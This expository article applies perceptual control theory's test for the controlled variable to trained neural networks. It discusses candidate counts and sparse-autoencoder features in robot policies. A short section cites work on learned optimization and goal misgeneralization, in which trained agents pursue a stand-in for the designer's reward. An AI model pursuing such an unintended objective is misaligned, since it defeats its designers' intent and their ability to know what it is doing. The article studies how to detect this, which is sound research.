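# Generating candidate controlled variables for trained networks

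## What the test checks and why it needs a guess first

A controlled variable is a quantity that a system's actions keep near some value despite disturbances. In the test for the controlled variable, a researcher picks a quantity, disturbs it, and checks whether the system's actions cancel the disturbance. If they do, the quantity may be the system's controlled variable. The test is part of perceptual control theory, an account of behavior that the control engineer William T. Powers began to develop in the 1950s. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) traces the theory to the biology of homeostasis (a body holding its temperature or blood sugar near a set level) and to the feedback devices Powers worked with during and after the Second World War.

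Psychologists have used the test on people and animals. In principle, a researcher could also use it on an artificial neural network to learn what its behavior is organized around. But the test can only check a quantity that somebody has already proposed. A trained network might control any of an enormous number of quantities, so much of the work is coming up with good candidates.

### The feedback loop

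Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, introduce the theory with a thermostat. A sensor measures the room's temperature. Control theorists call this measurement the perception, without implying that the thermostat experiences anything. The householder chooses a reference value, also called the setpoint, of say 20 °C. The thermostat subtracts the perception from the reference value to get the error, which drives the action, in this case heating. As the room warms, the perception rises and the error shrinks, which engineers call negative feedback. A disturbance is any outside influence, such as an open window or a hot oven, that would change the room's temperature if the thermostat did nothing.

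The psychologist Richard Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the loop as two equations. Slightly simplified, and for a heater that can run at any strength, they are

$$a = O\,(r - p), \qquad p = F a + d$$

Here $r$ is the reference value, $p$ the perception and $a$ the action. $O$ says how much heating a given error produces, and $F$ says how much a given amount of heating warms the room. The disturbance $d$ is the temperature the room would have with the heater off. Both equations hold at the same time, so one can substitute the first into the second. Writing $G$ for the product $FO$, which engineers call the loop gain, gives

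$$p = \frac{G}{1+G}\,r + \frac{1}{1+G}\,d$$

When $G$ is large, the first term is close to $r$ and the second is close to zero. The room stays near 20 °C, and a change in the weather has only $1/(1+G)$ of the effect it would have without the heating. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) estimated a loop gain of at least about 30 for people holding a cursor steady with a control stick. A thermostat with a gain of 30 would let through about 3% of a disturbance, so a cold snap that cooled the unheated room by 10 degrees would cool the heated one by about a third of a degree.

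Recording everything and looking for whatever moves with a system's actions tends to rule out the controlled variable, because control keeps that variable nearly still. A thermostat's heater output follows the weather closely, though the thermostat has no sensor outdoors, and hardly follows the room temperature. Powers found the same in his cursor experiments, in which a person used a stick to hold a cursor still against an invisible disturbance. The correlation between the stick and the disturbance was normally above 0.99, while the correlation between the stick and the cursor was normally below 0.1.

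### The steps of the test

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, a series of magazine articles for owners of home computers, listed nine steps. They condense to six:

1. Propose a quantity, defined well enough that someone can disturb it and measure it. "The car" will not do, but the car's speed or its distance from the curb will.
2. Work out how far a given disturbance would move the quantity if nothing opposed it.
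3. Apply the disturbance, in various amounts and directions.
4. Compare the actual movement with the prediction. If the two are about equal, stop, because the system is not controlling this quantity (or at least not against disturbances of this kind).
5. If the actual movement is much smaller, find out what opposed the disturbance. The opposition has to come from the system's actions, and the system has to be able to sense the quantity. When the researcher blocks the sensing, control should fail.
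6. Keep the proposal if it has passed everything so far, and otherwise revise it or replace it.

"Much smaller" is a matter of judgment, but in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, Powers (1995) asked for an actual effect at most a tenth of the predicted one.

The fifth step is important but easy to skip. In Powers's 1979 illustration, a life-sized statue fails to tilt when someone pushes it. An iron rod may be propping it up from behind, in which case the prediction was wrong and no control system exists. If instead motors tilt the base just enough to offset each push, the observer suspects a control system, assumes that it controls the statue's visible tilt, and covers a nearby photocell to block its sensing. This turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists, so the photocell served some other purpose. The relevant sensors are strain gauges in the base, which register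 where the statue's weight bears down. Once the observer disconnects them, a push tips the statue.

The observer proposed tilt, which passed every check except the last. Tilt was a proxy, a quantity that changes with the controlled variable in the situations examined but is not the one the system controls. Pushing harder would not have exposed the mistake, because every push disturbs both quantities together.

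Powers ran the sensing check in his 1978 experiments. One stick moved all four cursors on a screen, and each cursor also had its own random disturbance. The person chose a cursor and held it still. Covering that cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, but covering any of the others made no difference.

### The first step comes from outside

Steps two to six cover what to do with a proposal, but not how to produce one. Marken (2009) writes in *You Say You Had a Revolution* that the test "starts with a hypothesis". In his example, someone suggests that a beaver building a dam keeps the noise of running water near zero. A loudspeaker playing water sounds then serves as the disturbance, and the suggestion survives if the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops. A person who had only thought about water depth would have no reason to use a loudspeaker.

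A system's reaction to a disturbance does not reveal which variable it controls, so a researcher still has to guess one to test. In Marken's example, placing a heater near a thermostat's sensor changes the furnace's output. He points out that a device that controlled humidity could react the same way, so the change does not prove that the device controls temperature. Only testing each quantity separately can show which one it controls.

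We learn even less from a failed test. If the room's temperature moves by the full predicted amount, temperature is ruled out, but humidity, brightness and every other variable remain candidates. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on methods for evaluating psychological therapies, says only that the hypothesis is disconfirmed "and a new hypothesis is generated". Researchers have to come up with the new hypothesis from their own knowledge and imagination.

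People often fail to guess what someone is controlling, even when they watch it happen. In *Control blindness* (2017), Willett, Marken and colleagues showed people a short video of two pens pulling on a knotted rubber band. One person moved a pen around while a second person moved the other pen to keep the knot over a dot. Viewers had to say what the second person had been told to do. None of about 100 visitors to a university open day got it right, and many thought the person was drawing something. In an online version that mentioned the knot, 26 of 203 newcomers (13%) answered correctly. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped, as 5 of 40 succeeded, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen. Yet 139 of the 203 online newcomers found the right answer highly believable once they heard it.

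These viewers could only watch, without disturbing anything, and a researcher with weeks to spend would surely do better. Still, the gap between recognizing the answer and producing it was large, even in a task with only one knot and one dot. The viewers' wrong answers tended to describe what the pen did (the shape it traced, or its likeness to the other pen's path), when the pen's movements were only a means to an end.

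Researchers usually avoid the problem by studying cases where they already have a strong hunch. Jones and colleagues trained honey bees to feed from a sugar drop on an orange dot, and then turned on a fan. Distance from the food was the natural candidate, and 13 of the 14 bees landed on every recorded trial despite the wind. But the result also fits other candidates, such as how much of the bee's view the dot fills. The dot fills more of the view as the bee gets closer, and wind disturbs both the view and the distance. Using dots of different sizes might separate the two candidates, but a researcher would try that only after thinking of the second one.

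### What is different about a trained network

A neural network is a large calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers write a training program that changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the network takes in an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and outputs an action. The rule that determines the action from the observation is called its policy. The training program scores what happens with a number, the training reward, and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

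The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Researchers can record all of them, but they are unlabeled. Many networks also have a value head, which is trained to predict how much reward will follow from the current state. The training program uses that prediction as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

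A thermostat's designer knows what it controls because she chose the sensor and provided the dial. Nobody makes these choices for a trained network. The reward only shapes the weights during training, and different policies can get the same reward. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for staying near its charging station, and the station happens to be the warmest spot in every training room. A policy that stays near the station and a policy that stays warm would get the same reward, so the robot may be controlling temperature even though the designer specified distance to the station. The reward code is consistent with both policies, but moving the heat source away from the station might show which one the robot learned.

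Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a version of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked what objective a network would have if it were itself an optimizer, and how that objective would differ from the loss function (the score that training minimizes). The robot example doesn't require an optimizer, since a thermostat has a controlled variable without optimizing anything in their sense. Experiments have confirmed the general point. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports trained agents that pursued a stand-in for the reward when conditions changed, and finds that more varied training can reduce the problem. It also reports that the policy and the part that predicts reward had learned different stand-ins, so one part of a network may be a poor guide to what another part does.

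That paper judges the agent against the reward, so it calls the stand-in a proxy. In the test's terms, the stand-in may well be the controlled variable, and the rewarded quantity the proxy that a researcher would mistakenly propose.

So a researcher who wants to test a network needs candidates, that is, proposed quantities defined precisely enough to disturb and measure, and needs them from somewhere other than the designer's intentions. Four sources look usable:

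- A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned list, and each item, or feature, may point to a quantity that the first network keeps track of.
- A value head shows which changes in the situation raise or lower the network's own forecast of reward.
- Reward components are the separate terms of the training reward, or of a reward that researchers reconstruct from behavior, and each term usually refers to some measurable quantity.
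- Behavioral clustering groups recorded actions or episodes by similarity, without labels fixed in advance, and an outcome that stays constant within a group while the actions vary is worth proposing.

### How far anyone has tried this

No published study seems to have run the whole procedure on a trained network, from generating candidates through disturbing them to blocking the network's sensing. The closest work covers only part of the procedure or has a different purpose. Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, writes that the protocol is the same for natural and artificial systems, but does not report trying it on an artificial one. Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control*, built a game player out of feedback loops, without training, and knew its controlled variables because they had put them there. *A Mathematical Theory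 of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) disturbs 21 trained policies, each running a simulated robot with its weights frozen, but it measures how predictable the stream of states and actions is, not which quantity the policy holds steady.

The test is practical to run on networks, and in some ways they are easier subjects than bees. A simulator can replay the same episode from the same starting point with and without a disturbance, and a researcher can blank out a network's input more cleanly than they can block an insect's vision. But researchers lack a tested method for step one, guessing what the network controls. Most of the available methods come from work with other aims, such as explaining a network's outputs or inferring a reward from behavior, and success at those aims is only indirect evidence that a method will find the quantity a network controls.

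## What a candidate must specify and how many there are

A candidate is a quantity that a researcher can compute from things she can measure. In symbols,

$$q = f(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n)$$

where the $v$'s are measurable quantities, such as positions, speeds or pixel values, and $f$ is the rule that combines them. Marken gives the example of Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet. Here $f$ takes two inputs, his location and hers, and neither is the controlled variable by itself.

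The test needs a way to disturb $q$, a prediction of the unopposed effect, and a possible reference value. The reference value is often the easiest part, because a researcher can read it off the data. For example, Powers began each run of his cursor experiments with the disturbance switched off and noted where the person held the cursor.

The prediction matters because many quantities stay constant without being controlled. Physicists have the same problem with conserved quantities, which keep one value as a system changes. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) points out that any constant meets the usual definition. The number of walls in a room stays constant whatever a robot does there, but this is no evidence of control, because nobody would predict that a gust of wind should change it.

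### Why a label is not enough

Suppose an agent in a video game runs to a coin at the end of every level, and someone proposes that it controls "the coin". That could mean the straight-line distance to the coin, the length of the path still to run, whether the coin is on the screen, or the number of coins collected. The researcher has to pick one of these variables before she can predict the effect of a wall in front of the coin, because the wall lengthens the path but doesn't change the straight-line distance.

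For a delivery robot, "safety" might mean the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, or a forecast of a collision. A robot that keeps two meters from people will back off when a pedestrian approaches, whereas one that only limits its speed will not.

Even a word that sounds exact can refer to two candidates. In the lecture slides *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2008), a person has to keep the "size" of a rectangle constant by adjusting its width while a computer varies its height. Size could mean area (height times width) or perimeter (twice their sum).

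Suppose a rectangle starts at 100 by 100 and its height varies between 80 and 125. A person who keeps the area at 10,000 will vary the width between 125 and 80. The perimeter then stays between 400 and 410, though it would have ranged from 360 to 450 if the width had stayed at 100. A researcher who had only considered perimeter would see it barely change and might well conclude that it was the controlled variable. A larger disturbance would help her tell the two candidates apart. If the height drops to 50, a person controlling area widens the rectangle to 200, while a person controlling perimeter widens it to 150.

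### Counting the candidates

In a follow-up to his experiment with four cursors and one stick, Powers asked people to hold constant some aspect of the display other than a single cursor's position, without saying which. Most were baffled at first. They could keep two cursors level with each other, three in a straight line, or three at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 possibilities, including the four single positions, and the stick could control only one at a time.

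His count includes four of the six differences between pairs of cursors. The stick moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other way, so it could not change the difference between the first and third, or between the second and fourth. A researcher can drop any candidate that the system's actions cannot affect, but a great many usually remain.

Suppose a researcher logs ten variables while a trained agent runs. The ten variables, their 45 pairwise differences and their 45 pairwise ratios (counting $v_1/v_2$ and $v_2/v_1$ as one) make 100 quantities. The agent might control any of these only under some condition, such as keeping its distance from a wall only while it is moving fast. If a condition means that one of the ten variables is above or below its typical value, there are 20 conditions and 2,000 conditional candidates. Conditions on two variables at once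 add another 18,000. With 100 logged variables, the same method gives about 200 million candidates, even without sums, products, rates of change and averages over time.

Allowing weights makes the set of candidates infinite, because an agent could control $w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \ldots + w_{10}v_{10}$ for any choice of the ten weights. Rounding each weight to the nearest tenth between −1 and 1 still leaves about 17 trillion choices, which come in pairs with opposite signs.

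This growth is well known in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) lists every formula of up to ten symbols that uses one input variable, adjustable constants and six operations. It finds 5.2 million valid formulas, of which 134,234 remain after duplicates are removed. The longest target in a standard benchmark of physics formulas has 40 symbols. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) puts the number of ways to fill in that one layout at about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$, and notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

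Symbolic regression also has the advantage of starting with a column of output values that the right formula must reproduce. A search for controlled variables has no such column, but an exact formula may not be necessary, since a close approximation could still be enough to predict what the system will do.

### Does the theory narrow the list?

In *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016), the psychologist Andrew Wilson accepts that behavior runs in closed loops but complains that perceptual control theory "provides no guide to discovery". His main example is Marken's model of people rotating two flags with their hands. The model controlled quantities such as the relative angle of the flags and reproduced some of the results, but not the way people slip from opposed rotation into mirror-symmetric rotation as they speed up. Wilson thinks this is because Marken built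 the model to control the wrong quantity, and he says experiments in Wilson's own field point to the relative direction of motion.

Marken replied in the comments that the theory's equations severely constrain it and that it gives researchers a clear guide, which is to look for controlled variables. Another commenter cited Powers's list of eleven levels of perception, which runs from simple intensities up to principles and systems of ideas.

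Wilson seems to have the stronger argument here. The equations hold for any choice of $f$, so they can't be used to choose it, and a list that runs from brightness to principles excludes very little. He suggests studying what information a task makes available to the senses and proposing only quantities that the organism could get from it. The same restriction applies to a trained network, where $f$ must be something the network could compute from its inputs and any memory it has. This would rule out many candidates taken from a simulator's log, which usually records things the network never receives.

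### Candidates that behavior cannot separate

Some candidates are written differently but make identical predictions. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C also holds it at 68 °F, and it keeps the square of the Celsius temperature near 400. Similarly, any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so one conserved quantity implies infinitely many.

Suppose a system senses $p$, has a fixed reference value $r$, and acts according to some rule $a = O(r - p)$, where $O$ need not be a simple multiplier. Now take any function $g$ that always rises as $p$ rises, such as a logarithm or a change of units, and propose instead that the system controls $p' = g(p)$ with reference value $r' = g(r)$. Because $g$ never gives two values of $p$ the same result, one can run it backwards and write $p = g^{-1}(p')$. The system's rule becomes

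$$a = O\big(r - g^{-1}(p')\big)$$

This depends only on $p'$, and the error is zero exactly when $p' = r'$. The two descriptions give the same action in every situation, so no disturbance can distinguish them. A strictly decreasing function of $p$ works equally well.

The equivalence can fail when the reference value changes. Suppose a robot sometimes keeps three meters from a wall and sometimes six, and assume that the same output rule turns error into action at both distances. If the robot controls distance, an error of ten centimeters produces the same correction at both. If it controls the logarithm of distance, the correction at six meters is about half as large as at three. Recordings of a network's activations might also show whether it computes distance or its logarithm.

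*Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) describes a party game in which one player arranges four coins in a pattern and secretly writes down what it is. The guesser moves coins, and the first player corrects any move that spoils the pattern. The guesser stops when she can name three moves that will bring a correction and three that won't. She may then say the pattern was a Z, while the first player wrote down N and an onlooker saw a zigzag. This disagreement is harmless if all three expect the same corrections, because their names then describe the same candidate. It is serious if they expect different corrections.

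In other rounds, the guesser settles on a geometric pattern, but the player was keeping the coins in order of date. These are different candidates, because swapping two coins of the same kind but different dates would break the date order without changing the pattern.

For formulas with several inputs, the work on conservation laws offers a way to tell whether two candidates can be distinguished, which is to compare their gradients. A candidate's gradient lists how fast it changes with each input. If the two gradients point along the same line everywhere, whatever leaves one candidate unchanged also leaves the other unchanged, and the candidates are usually rescalings of each other. If the gradients point along different lines, some small change to the inputs moves one candidate and not the other, but the researcher has to be able to make that change. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled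 Perturbations* (2026) argues in general terms that what an experimenter can learn about the process behind behavior depends on how rich and controllable her disturbances are.

When two formulas are equivalent, a researcher can keep the shorter one. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) does this for fitted formulas by grouping those that behave identically, then comparing how much information it takes to write each one down. Keeping the shorter formula is only a convenience, because the network may compute the longer one.

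### Distance or angle?

In 2014 Marken compared two candidates that are nearly rescalings of each other. He used a pursuit tracking task, in which a target moves randomly up and down a screen and a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The obvious candidate is the vertical distance between target and cursor, with a reference value of zero. Most tracking research assumes this is the controlled variable.

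But the target and the cursor sat side by side, with a horizontal gap between them. Write $y$ for the vertical distance and $h$ for the gap. The person could instead be controlling the angle of the imaginary line that joins the two marks,

$$\theta = \arctan(y/h)$$

At any one gap, the angle is a rescaling of the distance, and both are zero when the marks are level, so a researcher who never varied the gap could not tell the angle and distance apart. Varying the gap is still not quite enough for the ordinary test, because the person cannot change the gap and so cannot cancel its effect on the angle.

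Marken avoided this problem by using computer simulations of a person controlling each quantity. The gap doesn't affect a simulated tracker that controls distance. For one that controls angle, doubling the gap roughly halves the angle that a given misalignment produces, which lowers the loop gain and makes the tracking worse.

Two people took part, R.M. (presumably Marken himself) and M.T. After some practice, each did ten one-minute trials in random order, one with an easy target and one with a difficult target at each of five gaps. The gaps ranged from 0 to 980 pixels (about 20 cm). To score a trial, Marken divided the variance of the vertical distance by the variance of the target's movement, which is the variance the distance would have had if the person had not moved the mouse. He then took the negative logarithm, so that better tracking got a higher score.

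Both people tracked worse as the gap widened. The angle model also got worse, but the distance model performed about equally well at every gap. Averaged over the two people, the squared correlation ($R^2$) between human and simulated performance was .99 for angle and .51 for distance. But a correlation only compares the shape of the decline, and the angle model tracked much better than the people at every gap. Marken had to add random noise, at 3% of the range of the model's output, to make it track as poorly as they did.

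He also tried to improve the distance model's fit by supposing that people control distance but see it less clearly when the marks are far apart. He had the model treat any error within a band around zero as no error, and made the band wider at wider gaps. With four extra parameters for the band's widths, the distance model matched the overall scores as well as the angle model did with its one noise parameter. One might prefer the angle model because it is simpler, but one could no longer choose between them by the scores.

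The detailed cursor movements could distinguish the angle model from the distance model. Marken compared each model's simulated cursor with the human cursor moment by moment, and the angle model's was closer at every gap. The difference was statistically significant for both people (p < .011 for M.T. and p < .025 for R.M.). At wide gaps, the human cursor wandered more around the target, as the angle model's did. The distance model's cursor instead stayed a steady distance from the target, at the edge of the band where the model detected no error.

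Two people are too few to show how people in general track a target, particularly if one of them designed the study. The experiment is more useful as a warning about candidates. Distance was the obvious candidate and passed the usual check, but it was probably a close proxy for something else.

In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) compared distance with another candidate, the distance from the cursor to where the target's current speed would soon take it. Neither of their models controlled angle. They analyzed tracking by 28 people and ran each model with 60 different assumptions about how long a person takes to react. For targets that moved in a regular wave, the new candidate did better at any delay above 120 milliseconds. For irregular targets it did better only above 300 milliseconds, and they concluded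 that people probably do not use a target's speed in this way when its movement is hard to predict. The best candidate therefore depended on how the target moved and on a delay that the researchers had to assume.

In research on how fielders catch baseballs, a new disturbance cast doubt on a candidate variable. Marken's slides report that McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser put cameras on fielders' shoulders in 1995 and found that, from the running fielder's viewpoint, the ball rose along a straight line. They proposed that fielders run so as to keep that line straight. Researchers later studied dogs catching Frisbees, which swerve, and found that the path was no longer straight. They then described it as a series of straight segments, but Marken argues that they should have dropped the straight path as a candidate. He proposes instead that the catcher controls the ball's vertical speed in the visual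 field and its sideways displacement, and his simulations fit both the Frisbee data and the original data.

### The follower example

A toy agent makes it easier to compare rival candidates. A lit beacon moves at random along a long row of numbered cells, and a trained agent, the follower, can step left, step right or stay. The beacon is in cell $b$ and the follower is in cell $x$. The follower stays about three cells to the left of the beacon.

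Over a long recording, the beacon's position has a variance of 100, so it is typically about 10 cells from its average. If the follower stood still, $x$ would be constant and the separation $b - x$ would also have a variance of 100. Instead, the separation stays near 3 with a variance of 0.25, as it would if, for example, it were exactly 3 for three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or 4 equally often. Its typical deviation is therefore half a cell, one twentieth of the 10 cells predicted for a stationary follower. This easily meets Powers's standard of one tenth and corresponds to a loop gain of about 19.

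Separation is a good candidate, but it has infinitely many neighbors. Consider $b - wx$ for a weight $w$ close to 1. If the small wobbles in separation are unrelated to the beacon's position, the variance of this quantity is

$$100(1-w)^2 + 0.25w^2$$

while the prediction for a follower that stands still is 100 for every $w$. Any weight between about 0.91 and 1.08 meets Powers's standard. The variance is even very slightly lower at $w = 0.9975$ than at $w = 1$, so picking the steadiest quantity would give the wrong answer by a hair. A better disturbance is to move both the beacon and the follower 100 cells to the right. That leaves $b - x$ unchanged but raises $b - 0.95x$ by 5, and a follower that controlled the second quantity would walk on until it was about two cells past the beacon.

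Other rival candidates come from asking what the follower might sense. All five candidates below stay nearly constant in the recording, because separation determines each of them. The table shows how far from the beacon the follower should settle after each of four disturbances. The light reaching the follower falls with the square of distance, and the block is low enough that the follower can still see the beacon.

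| Candidate | Beacon jumps to 3 cells left of the follower | Beacon gives 4 times the light | Beacon is twice as wide, with the same total light | Unlit block appears between them, 2 cells from the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, $b - x$ | 3, after crossing to the beacon's left | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance in either direction | 3, without moving | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Light reaching the follower | 3, without moving | 6 | 3 | 3 |
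| Width of the beacon as seen by the follower | 3, without moving | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 3, without moving | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Every pair of rows differs in at least one column. The jump separates the first candidate from all the others. Extra light separates the third from the second, fourth and fifth, extra width separates the fourth from the second and fifth, and the block separates the second from the fifth. The square of the distance, held near 9, has no separate row because it would match the second row in every possible column.

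## Candidates from sparse-autoencoder features

A network that controls a quantity has to compute something related to it, so researchers can look for candidates in its activations. But one layer (a stage of the calculation) may produce thousands of activations, and a single activation rarely represents just one quantity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than a layer has activations by spreading each quantity over many activations, so that each activation carries parts of many quantities. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate these quantities. Most of this work is on language models and some is on reward models (networks that score another network's outputs), but several studies from 2026 apply the method to agents.

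### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let the vector $h$ hold the activations of one layer at one moment. The encoder turns $h$ into a strength for each feature on the learned list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c)$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $c$, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A feature is active when its strength $z_i$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

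$$\hat{h} = h_0 + \sum_i z_i u_i$$

Each direction $u_i$ is a vector of length 1, and the constant vector $h_0$ can absorb the average activation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the following loss is small on average over a large collection of recorded activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared difference measures the decoder's error in reconstructing the activations. The sum penalizes the use of features, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

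*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with six features. As a robot arm comes down toward a bowl, the feature strengths are 0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0 and 0.5. The three active features stand for the arm approaching the bowl, the gripper closing next and the arm going down next. The inactive ones stand for conditions that are not yet true, such as the gripper holding the bowl.

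Some versions replace the sparsity penalty with a hard limit. TopK, for example, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Researchers usually report how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation.

This loss has no term for the network's actions or its environment. A feature is a direction that helps reconstruct activations using only a few active features at a time, and turning one into a candidate controlled variable takes several more steps.

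### From a feature to a candidate

Recent work on robots covers most of those steps. The robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two public models are OpenVLA and π0.5, and researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 runs of each task with the network's weights frozen and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied. Their OpenVLA autoencoders had 32,768 features each. At the layer they ended up using, only about 8% of these were ever active, which still left roughly 2,600.

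The next step is to choose which features to test for an effect on actions, since each test needs many new runs. Jin and colleagues picked out the turning points in the path of the robot's hand, grouped similar ones, and looked for features whose strength jumped or spiked at those moments. They then switched off the top five features one at a time, subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the activations so that the autoencoder's reconstruction error stayed in place. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. When they instead chose the features with the highest average strength, it fell only to 63.5%, and switching off random active features left it almost unchanged, at 68.7%. At least in this network, average strength was a worse guide to which features affect actions than changes in strength at turning points.

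If switching off a feature lowers the success rate, the actions depend on that feature, but it may have nothing to do with a controlled variable. Cutting the wire to the heater also stops a thermostat from working. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, switching off almost any high-ranking feature reduced the success rate from 96% to nearly zero, regardless of which ranking had selected it.

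To interpret the surviving features, Ahmed and colleagues wrote a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active, and if the feature was active in a large enough share of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to pass again on episodes not used to choose it, where the concept had to be true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. They also held named features at a high strength while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of the 14 concepts that described a movement, the share of steps in which the arm made that movement rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92.

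This check is strict, but it can only assign concepts already on the list. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, instead had a model that can read images write open-ended descriptions of the moments when a feature's strength rises. The model described one OpenVLA feature as "gripper hovers close to the moka pot handle without moving the pot". They then tested how well each description could pick out clips with high activity, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is guessing. The average over 12 pairs of features and tasks was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions, and one description scored 0.42.

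Even a good description of a feature can fit more than one variable. "Hovers close to the handle" could mean the gripper's distance from the handle or its height above it. In a simulator, a researcher can log both and see which better predicts the feature's strength. She can then slide the pot during a run and check whether the robot restores the quantity she chose. She should start by disturbing the pot rather than the feature, because adding to the feature's strength directly would give the network a false reading, and how it responds to that is a separate question from what it keeps steady in the world.

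### What features in agents describe

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small agent that learns rules during play. The agent moves nine objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. There are two possible rules. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the move fails.

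The autoencoder learned features for the shape of the chosen object and for the chosen bucket. Among the features that were right at least 80% of the time, at least one was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in every decision involving a given bucket. Another feature was active mainly at the start of an episode, when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1. Those moves succeeded about half the time, so the feature seems to mark the agent's first probe.

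These features describe what the agent does. If the agent controls anything, more natural candidates are the number of rejected moves or the match between its choices and the feedback so far, and no reported feature represents either. Similarly, viewers in the rubber-band experiment described the path of the pen and missed the position of the knot. Tan and colleagues may also have biased the result toward actions, because their loss includes an extra term that rewards features for predicting the agent's choices. The bucket features are also imprecise as a group. When at least one feature for a given bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only about 51% of the time.

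*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found features that look more like perceptions. One feature of π0.5 varied with the position of the robot's hand in space. The network receives only joint angles, images and text, so it has to work out the hand's position. That makes the position a legitimate candidate even though it is not an input.

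The same study came close to a disturbance test. One feature was active while the robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in the training data, then retrained the network so that it did not learn from them, which removed about 1.4% of the training signal. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The retrained robot took at least four times as long as the original, but it still did well on undisturbed tasks. The result suggests that how far the gripper is open before it reaches an object is a candidate controlled variable, with "open" as the reference value. But the experiment investigated which training data caused the recovery, and a robot might also reopen its gripper as a fixed step in a routine.

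### Why good control can hide a quantity

Sparse autoencoders may be especially likely to miss controlled variables, because control keeps a quantity nearly constant and the autoencoder's loss rewards reconstructing whatever varies most. The follower example shows how large this effect could be, though the calculation below concerns an invented agent and is not a reported result.

Suppose one of the follower's layers encodes the beacon's position and the separation at equal scale, in two directions at right angles:

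$$h = b\,u_1 + (b - x)\,u_2$$

With the variances from the recording (100 for the beacon's position and 0.25 for the separation), separation accounts for

$$\frac{0.25}{100 + 0.25} \approx 0.25\%$$

of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that rebuilt the beacon's position perfectly and always put the separation at 3 would have an explained variance of 99.75%, and most researchers would be delighted with it. It would also have thrown away the controlled variable.

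The charge for using features makes matters worse. Suppose the separation is 4, one cell above its average, and a feature with direction $u_2$ could represent the difference. The encoder gains by choosing the strength $z$ that minimizes

$$(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The best choice is $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the feature stays at zero when $\lambda$ is 2 or more. With $\lambda = 2$, a beacon 10 cells from its average position would still get a strength of 9.

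Better control makes the quantity harder to find. When the reference value is fixed, a loop gain of $G$ reduces the variance that disturbances cause in the quantity by a factor of $(1 + G)^2$. The follower's gain of 19 gives a factor of 400, and a gain of 30, like that of the people in Powers's cursor experiments, would give 961.

The result also holds if the layer has no separate direction for separation and instead encodes $b$ and $x$ at right angles. Because the two positions rise and fall together, a single direction halfway between their encoding directions captures nearly all the variance. The remaining direction, which carries the separation, has about 0.06%.

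The assumption of equal scale may be wrong. The follower has to act differently at separations of 2, 3 and 4, whereas the beacon's position along the row doesn't affect its next step. Training might therefore lead the network to magnify small differences in separation, particularly in layers close to the output. If a layer encoded separation at 20 times the scale of beacon position, the two would have equal variance, and an autoencoder would probably learn both. How much real networks do this has to be measured, and it probably varies by layer.

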